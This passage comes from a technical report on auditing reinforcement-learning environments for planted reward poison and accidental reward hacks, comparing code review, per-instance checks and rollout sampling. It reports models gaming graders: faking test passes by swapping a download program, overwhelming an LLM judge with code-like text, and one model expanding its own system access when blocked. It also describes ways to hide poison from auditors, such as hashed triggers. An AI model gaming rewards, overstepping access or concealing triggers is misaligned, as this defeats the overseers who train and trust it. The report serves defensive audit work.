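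Biyani and Dvijotham also asked a language model to judge the same altered tasks directly. It had access to the code, and they took the majority vote of five judgements. When both methods used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard (60.2% against 57.0%). But it declared the other 39.8% free of conflict, while SpecGuard cleared only 8.1% and called the rest inconclusive. If an auditor rechecks SpecGuard's inconclusive tasks along with its reported conflicts, that covers about 92% of the altered tasks and roughly 24% of the unaltered ones. At the same rates, the worked example's 100,000 task instances would yield about 24,000 false alarms, or 6,000 if the auditor followed up only the reported conflicts.

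SpecGuard is also narrower than a safety audit, because it only checks whether any solution could satisfy both the task description and the tests. An honest patch still passes the Norvik verifier above, so a tool of this kind would report no conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham also assume that the task description is trustworthy, which puts the poisoned prompts that Guo and colleagues used outside the method's scope.

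### What the code does not contain

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of open-source compression tools found on most Linux systems, shows how an attacker can get malicious code past someone who reads the source. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported on a public security mailing list that the two latest versions contained the backdoor. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers.

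The attacker had stored the payload in compressed files that looked like test data. The script that started to unpack it was in the release archives, which Linux distributors download, but not in the public source repository. It ran only when someone was building a package for distribution, on a certain type of Linux machine with particular build tools. The finished backdoor acted only inside the program that handles remote logins. An auditor who read only the repository would have missed the script, and one who built the software on a different kind of machine would have seen nothing happen. Freund noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long and only then traced the problem to the code. This is a point in favour of auditing transcripts as well as code.

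Training environments contain many similar hiding places, such as sample spreadsheets, database snapshots and saved web pages. An auditor can compare the supplier's release with its repository and check which programs open each binary file. A test file that the build process unpacks and executes would be a strong warning sign.

Reading an environment's code also misses any code downloaded at run time. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line work, the grading script downloads an installer from the internet. In an exploit by Wang and colleagues, the agent replaced the download program, so the grader received a fake installer and reported passing tests. Whoever controls a download server could presumably also supply a fake installer, without leaving any trace in the environment's files. The remedy is to save a copy of each download, read it and allow the environment to use only the saved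 copies.

Some verifiers are language models, and nobody can read from their weights which answers they will accept. The auditor can read the instructions the model receives and the code that inserts the policy's answer into them, but the model may have weaknesses that neither reveals, even if the instructions are sound. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers have got such judges to accept an answer consisting only of a colon. Single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average rate of wrongly accepted answers to 80.6% for one model and 6.0% for another. One verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% when they came from a stronger model. These weaknesses are accidental, but a judge deliberately trained to favour certain answers would be at least as hard to expose by reading.

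Even in principle, no tool can read the code of any environment and always tell whether it will ever give a planted reward. Such a tool could also determine whether any program ever ends, because we could build an environment that runs the program to the end and then gives a planted reward. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program ends. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this limit to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

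These theorems rule out a tool that works on every program, but a person can still understand a particular verifier, and a developer can refuse one that is too tangled to follow. An attacker can still deliberately hide what the code checks for. Instead of naming Norvik, the code could compute a hash of the company's name (a number from which nobody can easily work back to the name) and compare it with a stored value. The reader would see that there is a condition but not what meets it, though an unexplained hash in a grader would be reason enough to reject the environment.

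### What a reading of 50 environments is worth

In the earlier worked example, an auditor who reads 50 of the 500 environments has a 41% chance of finding a poisoned one if they recognize every poisoned environment they read, and about a 23% chance if they have a 50% chance of recognizing each one.

The sensitivity of 0.5 is an assumption, but it is hardly pessimistic, because human reviewers also overlook flaws in code they have read. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a result in which a language model was 55.4% accurate at judging whether software patches were malicious. If half of the patches were malicious, that is little better than guessing.

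It is tempting to make up for weak readers by having each environment read twice. If each reading misses a poisoned environment with probability m, and ρ is the correlation between the two misses, both readings miss it with probability

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each reading misses half of the problems (m = 0.5) and the misses are independent (ρ = 0), the probability that both readings miss a given problem is 0.25, so the pair has a sensitivity of 0.75. If the misses are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), that probability is 0.5, and the second reading adds nothing.

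The truth is probably somewhere in between. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judge models carry about as much information as two independent votes. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. Those models were judging answers and not auditing code, so the figure is only a rough guide. The table applies it to the example, along with the option of using the second reader's time on new environments:

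| Plan | Sensitivity for each environment read | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Read 50 environments once | 0.50 | 23% |
| Read the same 50 twice, identical misses | 0.50 | 23% |
| Read the same 50 twice, ρ = 0.44 | 0.64 | 28% |
| Read the same 50 twice, independent misses | 0.75 | 32% |
| Read 100 environments once | 0.50 | 41% |

Reading a new environment is a better use of time than having a second person read one that has already been read, even when the two readers' misses are independent. Here, the first reading of an environment has a sensitivity of 0.5, and a second adds at most 0.25.

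Separate readings of the same code tend to miss the same problems. Two readers with the same training are fooled by the same disguise, and so are two runs of the same language model. The readings may also rely on the same incomplete list of files. If the list for XZ Utils had left out the build script in the release archives, ten careful readings would all have missed it.

Misses can also be correlated between environments, if the attacker disguises every copy of the poison in the same way. Suppose five of the 500 environments are poisoned, and the reader has a 50% chance of spotting the poison in each. If misses are independent, reading all 500 has a 97% chance of finding at least one poisoned environment. If all five share a disguise that the reader either sees through everywhere or misses everywhere, the chance is only 50%. To improve on that, the auditor has to use a different method,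 such as running the environments' verifiers on chosen answers.

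## What does checking individual task instances catch?

An auditor can run a verifier on chosen answers for only one task instance at a time, because the verifier grades answers to a specific task. Checking an instance also covers its own prompt, starting files and tests, which a reading of the shared code leaves out. However, an attacker may have altered only a handful of instances, and the auditor will miss the changes unless the sample includes one of them.

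### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

The easiest check is to read the instance. It is also the only one of the five checks that catches the poisoned prompts Guo and colleagues used, because their verifier was sound. A reader can recognize these prompts because each contains a rule that makes the model accept or refuse requests according to a random number, followed by one demonstration of accepting and one of refusing.

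The next check is to run the reference solution, which the verifier should pass. This finds verifiers that reject correct work. It is weak against poison because an attacker can add a reward for bad behaviour without changing the reward for honest work, and may also have written the reference solution. It can still catch a reward that reverses when the trigger is present, as in one of the grid worlds of Ashcraft and colleagues. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version of the check to repair a benchmark of 731 programming tasks. After one engineer had corrected a task's instructions, a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the corrected instructions. The correction was accepted only if that solution passed.

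The third check is to submit an empty solution and some wrong ones. All 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark pass the reference solution and fail an empty patch, but this is weak evidence that the tests are sound, since Rajan later got wrong patches past them in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Wrong solutions reveal more if they have the right form. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a machine-learning task whose checker looked for three accuracy figures in a report and for a file containing the trained model. The agent passed by making up the figures and saving an empty model file, though an entirely empty submission would have failed. Some wrong solutions work on many tasks. Under the original grading setup of SWE-Bench Pro, a script that replaced the Python program with one that prints "PASSED" got full marks without changing the code it was supposed to fix.

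An auditor can also take the reference solution's output and damage it in known ways. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks without using a language model. The 780 damaged outputs included scaled values, added noise, shuffled rows and missing numbers. Thirty-five of the 40 graders rejected every clearly wrong output. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when every location was missing. Another accepted a map with all its values multiplied by 1.34. Attacking models had found none of these five weaknesses, perhaps because they look for ways to avoid the work, and a slightly wrong answer often takes as much work as a right one. This check should be well suited to finding graders that someone has deliberately given too wide a tolerance or made to ignore a field.

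The most expensive check is to have a model search for a wrong answer that earns the reward. The model succeeds much more often if it can read the verifier's code. On 102 terminal tasks (tasks that an agent does by typing commands), *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports that access to this code raised the success rate of a single attack from 23% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 70% to 99% for Claude Opus 5. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that rewards a program for running faster than a reference program. One exploit was to slow down the reference program. No attacker found it in 49 attempts without the code, while attackers with the code used it twice. A planted rare-action branch is probably similar, because few attackers would find it by chance, but one that has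 read the condition can try to meet it.

Auditors also have to check that an attacker's passing answers are actually wrong. When Rajan's attacker could not see the reference solution, 31% of its passing "exploits" were correct fixes.

The table shows what each check can expose, assuming the poison affects the drawn instance. It omits run-time content, which no instance check can reveal.

| Check | Constant flaw | Conditional branch | Poisoned instance | Rare-action branch |
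|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt and grading data | No | No. The trigger may be in plain view, but not its effect. | Yes | Only if the unusual route uses the instance's own files |
| Run the reference solution | Only if right work fails | Only if right work fails | Only if the attacker changed the tests and not the reference | No |
| Run empty and wrong solutions | If it accepts many wrong answers | If it accepts many wrong answers | If the altered tests accept them | No |
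| Damage the reference output | If it accepts answers that are nearly right | If it accepts answers that are nearly right | If the altered tests accept them | No |
| Search with an attacking model | Often | Often, if the model can read the code | Only if a wrong answer earns the reward | Sometimes, if the model can read the code |

These entries are inferences from how the checks work. All the measurements above concern accidental flaws, except those of Guo and colleagues. The simpler checks are still needed alongside the more resource-intensive ones, since only reading exposes a harmful prompt with a sound verifier.

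Most of these checks would miss the flaw in the Norvik verifier from the earlier example. The verifier would reject an ordinary wrong patch, and only an attacker that has seen the code is likely to try one that turns off the certificate check.

### What audits of task instances have found

Verifiers can accept wrong work or reject right work, and published audits often count both as "broken". *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, the largest audit of terminal tasks, counted only cases where the verifier accepted wrong work. Three models attacked 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the verifiers, and found 409 hackable tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A language model judged whether each passing attempt was a hack, and people who checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack found no false positives. In one task,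 the agent had to add a dependency to a service's settings. It added the line as a comment, which has no effect, but the verifier accepted it because it only searched for the text.

Two earlier papers give lower counts for what seems to be the same audit, with the same three models and 3,632 successful hacks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists 331 hackable tasks, 14 of them in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zhong and colleagues count 323, with 13 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The whole increase from their paper to the latest one comes from the Terminal-Bench family, which went from 85 hackable tasks to 171, while the largest source, SETA, stayed at 238. Planning on roughly a fifth of all tasks being hackable therefore seems fair, but the 53% for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is much less certain, because the earlier counts put it at about 15%.

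These rates also reflect a lot of searching. Bercovich and colleagues made over 40,000 attempts, more than 20 per task, then ran a second round on the most promising 395. They describe the exploits as specific to each task rather than to the software that runs the benchmark, so an auditor who read only the shared code would probably have missed most of them.

The audits of SWE-Bench Pro mostly found the opposite fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

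Dan and colleagues later repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and retired 89, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the work. Sorting those 480 tasks by the direction of the fault gives a very different picture from the total:

| Effect on grading | Main defect | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right work | Faulty grading setup or container | 247 |
| Rejects right work | Tests require something the instructions never mention | 141 |
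| Rejects right work | Instructions contradict the tests | 15 |
| Accepts incomplete work | Tests miss part of the task | 34 |
| Makes the task too easy | Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 22 |
| Other | Miscellaneous | 21 |

Of the 480 tasks, 403 (84%) had defects that can make correct solutions fail. One task asked for the names of installed Mac applications. The instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". The tests for a new cache were instead too lenient. They covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that stored nothing would pass.

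The 34 tasks with insufficient tests are 4.7% of the benchmark. OpenAI's figures for the same fault are similar, at 4.1% from the agents and 9.4% from the engineers. Rajan got wrong patches past the repaired tests, so the true share of hackable tasks is probably higher. Dan and colleagues also counted each task only once, under its main defect, so some tasks in the first three rows may accept wrong work too.

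For an auditor worried about what a model learns, accepting wrong work is usually a worse fault than rejecting correct work, because the model learns nothing from a prompt on which every response fails. But when a task has both faults, honest solutions can fail while a single hack passes, and GRPO then strongly reinforces the hack because it is the only success.

Two types of check used in the repair flagged mostly different tasks. A language model that compared instructions, tests and reference solutions without running anything flagged 161 tasks. A second audit, which examined failed attempts by strong agents, flagged 54, of which the language model had caught only 15. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because a supposed leak of the solution was not a leak.

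### How many instances to draw

In the worked example, 20 of the 100,000 task instances are poisoned. If an auditor draws 1,000 at random, each poisoned instance has a 1% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore about 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 14,000 draws, as calculated earlier.

Accidental flaws are much easier to find. If 20% of instances are hackable, the chance that 14 random draws include none is 0.8^14, or 4.4%, so 14 draws give a better than 95% chance of including at least one. (This assumes the draws come from the whole pool, since instances built from the same template may share a flaw.) Poisoned instances are a thousand times rarer, so the sample must be about a thousand times larger. An auditor who finds 20 hackable instances in a sample of 100 could wrongly conclude that the audit would also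 catch poisoning, when the chance that the sample includes a poisoned instance is only 2%.

These figures assume a check that never misses. If the check has an independent 50% chance of missing each affected instance, the numbers rise to about 28,000 draws for the poison and 29 for the accidental flaws. Auditors could measure the miss rate by planting flaws here too, as with branches hidden in code. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants flaws to study agents. It adds hidden solutions and readable tests to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, so that anyone can tell when an agent uses them.

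Checking 14,000 instances is far more practical with a model than by hand. Dan and colleagues' 404 hours come to about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that their last two audits flagged. At that rate, engineers would need 28,000 hours to check 14,000 instances. Rajan's first attacking model cost $1.43 for 50 tasks. At that price, the model fees would be about $400 for 14,000 instances and $2,900 for all 100,000, plus the cost of running the tests. The attack was brief and the model fairly weak, but the price suggests that a developer could afford to run some automated checks on everything.

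The auditor would then have to pick out the poisoned instances from a large number of hits. If 20% of 14,000 instances are hackable by accident and the search finds them all, it would return about 2,800 accidental flaws and three poisoned instances. They would be hard to tell apart because a wrong patch that passes looks much the same in both cases.

### Comparing an instance with its twin

A trigger makes the reward depend on something that should not matter. An auditor can detect this directly by copying the instance, changing one feature, and submitting the same answers to both versions. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. For the Norvik verifier, the copy would use another company's name throughout the prompt, files and tests. A failing patch that turns off the certificate check gets a reward of 1 on the original and 0 on the copy.

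The pair shows that the company's name determined the grade. That is much harder to explain as an accident than the reward of 1 alone, which could be just another flaw. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the patch is correct or find the condition in the code, so the comparison works even if the code contains only a hash of the name.

Comparing each instance with its twin also helps the auditor separate planted conditions from accidental flaws among the 2,800 hits. A planted condition stops rewarding the wrong answer once the trigger is gone, while most accidental flaws should still reward it in the twin because they don't depend on the company's name.

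The auditor usually won't know which feature to change, but can change many at once, such as names, dates and file paths. If the reward changes, the auditor makes another twin with only half of the changes. If that twin's reward also differs from the original's, the trigger involves a feature in that half. Otherwise, it involves one in the other half. Repeating this six times is enough to find one relevant feature among 64. The method also works when a trigger needs several features together, since changing any one of them switches it off.

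But the answers have to be well chosen. A failing patch that leaves the certificate check on gets 0 from both twins, so the poison stays hidden. Answers that an attacking model has already found are a good place to start. Some changes legitimately affect the grade, such as new numbers in a mathematics problem. Some graders also give different results on identical runs, so the auditor should grade the original twice before trusting a difference. When comparing patches, Rajan similarly ran the reference solution twice and discarded any input on which the results differed.

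Comparing twin copies of a task instance reveals grading that depends on a condition that differs between them. It would miss a constant flaw, which rewards the same wrong answers in both copies. It would also miss the prompts of Guo and colleagues, because their verifier grades both copies correctly.

### Scanning every instance

An auditor may not need to sample to find triggers in the text of the prompts. A program can split every prompt into overlapping runs of about eight words, count how many instances contain each run, and list the runs that occur in more than a few instances but in fewer than a few per cent. An attacker usually needs repetition, because a model won't learn a trigger from only one or two examples. Guo and colleagues' 200 poisoned prompts all have the same format. If the wording of the rule is also the same, it would stand out among 8,000 mathematics problems as a long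 passage that recurs in exactly 200 of them. Because the scan covers every instance, there is no risk of leaving the poisoned ones out of a sample when they are rare.

Attackers have a reason to avoid the triggers that are easiest to spot, though. In experiments with supervised fine-tuning on web tasks, Boisvert and colleagues found that with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger made of 100 random tokens (the word fragments a model processes) worked 8.4% of the time, while one in natural language worked 98.2% of the time. A natural-language trigger can also vary its wording from one prompt to the next, so a search for exact matches would miss it. Grouping prompts by meaning might still find it, but would produce more false alarms.

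A condition on a company's name is harder for a scan to pick out. The 20 poisoned instances in the worked example might all mention Norvik, but thousands of harmless names could appear about as often. The scan produces a list of suspect names, and the auditor can then make a twin of one instance for each. If the list has 3,000 names, testing them all takes 3,000 comparisons, far fewer than 14,000 random draws. One instance per name is enough if the branch depends on nothing else in the task and one of the submitted answers triggers it.

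The scan fails when the trigger is an unusual combination of common features, like the arrangements of hazards that Ashcraft and colleagues used, because there are too many possible combinations to list and test. An auditor who can't read the condition in the environment's code still needs the random sample of 14,000 task instances to find such a trigger.

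## What do sampled rollouts show that code and task checks do not?

Scanning the prompts and reading the code can both miss a trigger that combines several common features. But if the model meets that combination during training, a rollout records what followed. Rollouts also contain things that did not exist before training began, such as the contents of a live web page or a trick the model worked out. However, an auditor who reads rollouts learns only what the environment did in those attempts.

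### What a rollout records

A complete record contains the model's actions, the environment's replies and the reward, and usually the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. In the earlier Norvik example, a rollout in which the verifier's poison took effect would contain a prompt about Norvik, a patch that turns off the certificate check, the output of the failing tests and a reward of 1. An auditor could see that the reward doesn't fit the test results without having read the verifier or suspected that company names mattered.

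Sampled rollouts also record what happened when the software ran, so they reflect compiled programs and downloaded files that a code auditor may only be able to list as unread. They show how often something happens, too.

How much a rollout shows depends on what the developer saves. If the log omits the test output, the Norvik rollout shows only a plausible patch and a passing result.

### The model has to reach the poison

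Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built programs that search agent transcripts for signs of flaws in benchmarks. To get examples for developing these programs, they planted flaws, and in one set of tasks they gave the model the correct solution. Every task in that set had the flaw, but most of the rollouts showed little or no trace of it. The models often did the work honestly, and some failed with their own solution while the correct one was available.

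A poison's firing rate is therefore partly a property of the policy, and it changes as training goes on. In the worked example, the poison acts in 10% of the 1,280 rollouts of the 20 affected instances. Suppose that figure is an average over eight passes through the tasks, with 8 rollouts of each instance in each pass, and that the model starts to reach the poison only halfway through:

| Pass | Firing rate | Rollouts with the poison, out of 800,000 | Chance that 10,000 random rollouts from this pass include one |
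|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 5% | 8 | 10% |
| 6 | 10% | 16 | 18% |
| 7 | 25% | 40 | 40% |
| 8 | 40% | 64 | 55% |

The firing rates are invented, but one would expect a rise like this when the poison increases reward. An auditor who samples only the first half of the run finds nothing, however large the sample. Sampling the last pass gives the best chance of finding the poison, but by then the model has learned the behaviour. As a partial solution, Mohl and colleagues suggest combining scanners with agents that deliberately look for shortcuts. Such an agent could attempt the tasks before training starts and produce some of the rollouts that the policy would produce only later.

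### A judge that the model learned to overwhelm

One accidental flaw in a verifier was found only because a model was training against it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1,120 tasks, built at Meta, in a simulated smartphone. The verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a correct sequence that annotators prepared. It checks fixed values exactly and uses a language model to judge whether free text is equivalent to the reference.

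When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit the judge. In tasks where the only state-changing action is to send the user an answer, it filled the message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, which caused the judge to accept the answer. One such message starts with an ordinary sentence about the user's calendar, then turns into template code with nested conditions. Adding the same check on message style to every task stopped the exploit.

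The other two kinds of audit would probably not have caught this. The weakness was in a language model, so there was no faulty line of code to read. Froger and colleagues tested their verifier on single tasks, by altering correct actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, and on 450 attempts that people had labelled. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time. But that score covers only the attempts in the test set, and a policy in training soon produces kinds of attempts that the set doesn't include. An attacking model might have found the trick, as others have found short phrases that fool judges.

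The case is only partly encouraging about deliberate poisoning. The strings grew more complex over time, which suggests that simpler ones had already earned some reward and that the policy could improve on them gradually. If an attacker trained a judge to accept a secret password, the policy couldn't improve this way, because it would get no reward until it produced the whole password. The attacker would therefore have to put the password where the model could find it, for example in a task's files.

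### Faults that leave nothing in the transcript

Mohl and colleagues warn that scanners cannot find flaws that are not visible in the transcript, such as faulty scoring functions. A reader can see the reward but not how it was calculated.

Two AI developers have reported faults of this kind. Both try to keep the reward from depending on the chain of thought, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos Preview's training. The error had also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI disclosed that graders had scored chains of thought in some training runs for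 several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well people can monitor the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

These were accidents, and there is no sign that they produced any hidden behaviour. A transcript looks the same whether or not the grader has read the reasoning in it, so reading more rollouts would hardly have helped. To find the problem, somebody had to check what the training software passed to the grader.

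Someone could hide a deliberate poison in the same place. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for any working program and 1.2 if the program also contains a subtle security hole. Each rollout shows a working program and a high reward. The reader would have to notice the hole or know that 1.2 is higher than the reward should be.

An auditor can narrow this blind spot by regrading the sampled rollouts with a separately written verifier. Any difference between the two rewards needs an explanation, and it will stand out even if the reader has missed the security hole. Regrading requires the developer to save the final state of each attempt, such as the finished files, along with the text. It doesn't help against poisoned prompts like those of Guo and colleagues, but those are visible in the rollout.

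### How often readers and scanners recognise a flaw

Mohl and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how well automated scanners do. Their four scanners are instructions to a language model, each describing one kind of flaw:

- Access to the answer: the agent can get hold of information that lets it pass without doing the task.
- Tool failure: the agent fails because something in the environment is broken.
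- Guessing: a random or half-informed guess has a good chance of passing.
- Answer format: the task doesn't specify the form of the answer, so the grader may reject right answers.

They wrote the instructions using one set of transcripts, froze them, and tested them on another set from five benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scanner models. Five people graded the transcripts from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects the result), and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flaw. The table gives each scanner's sensitivity and its specificity, which is the share of sound transcripts that it left alone:

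| Flaw | Flawed transcripts confirmed by people | GPT-5.4: sensitivity, specificity | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity, specificity | Flagged by either: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 62 | 0.70, 0.84 | 0.42, 0.95 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Tool failure | 10 | 0.74, 0.89 | 0.17, 0.92 | 0.78, 0.83 |
| Guessing | 19 | 0.93, 0.86 | 0.44, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.83 |
| Answer format | 20 | 0.25, 0.97 | 0.45, 0.89 | 0.61, 0.87 |

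The estimates have wide margins of error because there were so few confirmed cases. For tool failure, GPT-5.4's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00. The labels may also be unreliable, because the graders of these transcripts could see what the scanners had written. On the earlier set, which people had labelled without seeing the scanners' output, GPT-5.4's sensitivity for access to the answer was only 0.53.

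For answer format, GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity is 0.25, although it had flagged 14 of the 20 flawed transcripts that people confirmed (0.70). The estimate is lower because it corrects for how Mohl and colleagues chose transcripts to review: they included a far larger share of the flagged ones than of the unflagged ones. If an auditor reads 25 of 100 flagged transcripts and 25 of 900 unflagged ones, for example, each flagged transcript read stands for 4 and each unflagged one for 36. After this kind of weighting, the six flawed transcripts that GPT-5.4 missed count for much more than the 14 it flagged.

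Adding a second scanner model brought the share of answer-access flaws caught by at least one model to 75%. If the two models' misses had been independent, the share would have been 83%, so the models tend to miss the same flaws, as two readers of the same code do.

Many false alarms occurred because the scanner lacked information about what the task was meant to be. GPT-5.4 often reported difficulty setting up software as a broken tool in CORE-Bench, where setup is part of the task. It also treated a simulated customer's ordinary answers as leaks in another benchmark. But the scanners also found real problems. In one SWE-bench rollout, the agent found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the comments.

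These flaws were all accidental, and nobody had tried to disguise them. The closest figures for deliberate poisoning are still those from Boisvert and colleagues, whose four safety models caught between 0% and 69% of the poisoned samples.

### How many rollouts an audit needs

Mohl and colleagues also worked out how many transcripts somebody must examine to rule out a given rate of flaws. If 5% of transcripts are flawed and a human reader recognises 80% of the flawed ones, the approximate formula for detection probability gives 74 transcripts for 95% confidence. With a scanner that recognises half, it gives 119. Mohl and colleagues round these to about 75 and 120. (They also give 199 and 99 transcripts for a 2.5% rate, with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a perfect reader. Those numbers fit a rate of 3%. At 2.5%, the formula gives 239 and 119.)

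These are manageable samples, but a poison can be thousands of times rarer than 5%. In the worked example, it acts in 128 of 6.4 million rollouts. If an auditor reads 10,000 random rollouts and never misses anything, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 128 is

1 − (1 − 10,000/6,400,000)^128 = 18%

A 95% chance requires the roughly 150,000 rollouts calculated earlier. At five minutes each, reading them would take 12,500 hours.

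Scanners can get through that number, but someone then has to check the clean rollouts they flag. If GPT-5.4 had the same sensitivity and specificity for the poison as for access to the answer, an auditor would need to scan about 211,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of flagging a poisoned one, and the scan would also flag around 34,000 clean ones. On the same assumption, an auditor using Sonnet 4.6 would need to scan about 352,000 rollouts, but the scan would flag only some 18,000 clean ones. Although Sonnet 4.6 misses more, it can be the better choice if human time is scarcer than computing power and there are enough rollouts to scan.

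### Reading the most distinctive actions first

A scanner looks for what its instructions describe, and nobody can describe a poison in advance. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) give an example involving an accidental flaw in *Hodoscope*. They showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent's command that listed a project's version history, which contained the answer. The model called the command "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report about the exploit.

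Their tool, Hodoscope, makes no judgement about what is bad. It compares groups of rollouts, such as those of different models on the same tasks, and shows a person what one group does unusually often. A language model first summarises each action in general terms, without the names of files or projects. The tool converts each summary into a point on a map, on which similar actions are close together, and estimates how densely each group fills each area. For group g, the score of a point on the map is

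density of group g − average density of the other groups

The tool combines this score with each action's distance from the actions already read to decide what a person should read next. The reviewer starts with the actions most characteristic of the group and avoids reading many similar ones.

On three collections of rollouts, reviewers following this order would have reached the first confirmed misbehaviour after 1, 4 and 3 actions on average. In random order, they would have needed 6, 91 and 29, which is 6 to 23 times as many. The tool also found a previously unreported flaw in the programming benchmark Commit0 that let agents recover the deleted code from the version history. After the maintainers removed that history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

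The saving may be smaller for a rare poison. In two of the collections, the misbehaviour made up 1.1% and about 2% of the actions in the group of interest. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan caution that a behaviour in very few rollouts may not form a visible cluster, and that the method loses much of its advantage when all groups misbehave equally often. In the worked example, the poison acts in 0.002% of all rollouts, which is far too rare to show up on one large map. Mapping smaller groups of rollouts would help. In the last of the eight passes described above, each poisoned environment has 1,600 rollouts, and the poison acts in about 13 of them, or 0.8%. An auditor could compare those 1,600 rollouts with the same environment's rollouts from the first pass. This approach is untested, and the many ordinary actions in each rollout would dilute the signal.

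### What laboratories report about their own reviews

Anthropic checks its environments before training and then monitors the rollouts. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the first check found and fixed numerous problems in the environments for Claude Mythos Preview, including possible reward hacks. The rollouts revealed faults that this check had not caught in time, as the model sometimes gave itself more access to the system it was running on when something blocked it. Anthropic has not measured how effective the check is.

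According to a summary of the model's system card, *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts. It used tools that summarise transcripts and then summarise the summaries. In the worked example, reviewing 300,000 random rollouts would give a 95% chance of flagging at least one poisoned rollout, even if the review recognised only half of the poisoned rollouts in the sample. A review based on summaries may not recognise even half, because a poisoned rollout may differ from a clean one in a single line, the kind of detail a summary leaves out. Anthropic says that it cannot definitively rule out data poisoning. It has tested its monitoring with simulated attacks, but only on one key component of the system.

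In August 2026, OpenAI also said that its monitoring had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, and that it was extending its monitoring of chains of thought. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* adds that the new system runs at every token the model produces and passes on anything worrying for further review. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described failures of a long-running model that appeared in internal use and that no pre-deployment test had caught. These failures did not come from a training run, but as in *Gaia2*, some behaviour appeared only once the model had the time and opportunity.

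These are the companies' own accounts, and they concern misbehaviour in general. They give no figures for how often the monitoring would miss a planted behaviour.

### Drawing the rollouts that matter more

The sample sizes above assume that every rollout has the same chance of selection. An auditor with a training log can improve on this by also choosing some rollouts deliberately. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for transcripts such as successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts at tasks whose scores vary widely between attempts, and successes on hard tasks by a model that failed easier ones.

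A simple rule is to read only rollouts that earned a reward. If 40% of the rollouts in the worked example earned one, the pool containing the 128 poisoned rollouts shrinks from 6.4 million to 2.56 million, and 10,000 draws have a 39% chance of including a poisoned rollout. But this rule misses a poison that works by withholding reward. A verifier that fails every solution with proper security checks would teach the model to leave those checks out, and the evidence would be in the unrewarded rollouts.

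Financial auditors have a more general method, monetary-unit sampling, which treats each dollar in the accounts as a sampling unit. This makes them more likely to examine large invoices, where an error could cost the most. Suppose a company's invoices add up to $5 million and the auditor wants to examine 100 of them. The auditor lines up the invoices, picks a random dollar within the first $50,000 and every 50,000th dollar after it, and examines the invoices that contain those dollars. An invoice for $500 has a 1% chance of selection, one for $5,000 has a 10% chance, and one for $50,000 or more is certain to be selected.

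In training, the counterpart of the dollar amount is how strongly a rollout changes the model. The absolute value of A in the GRPO formula is a convenient measure of this, although the actual effect also depends on response length and other details. In the groups of eight described earlier, a lone success has a weight of 2.65, and each success in a group with four has a weight of 1. An auditor who samples by this weight never draws from a group in which all eight pass or all eight fail, because the weights there are zero.

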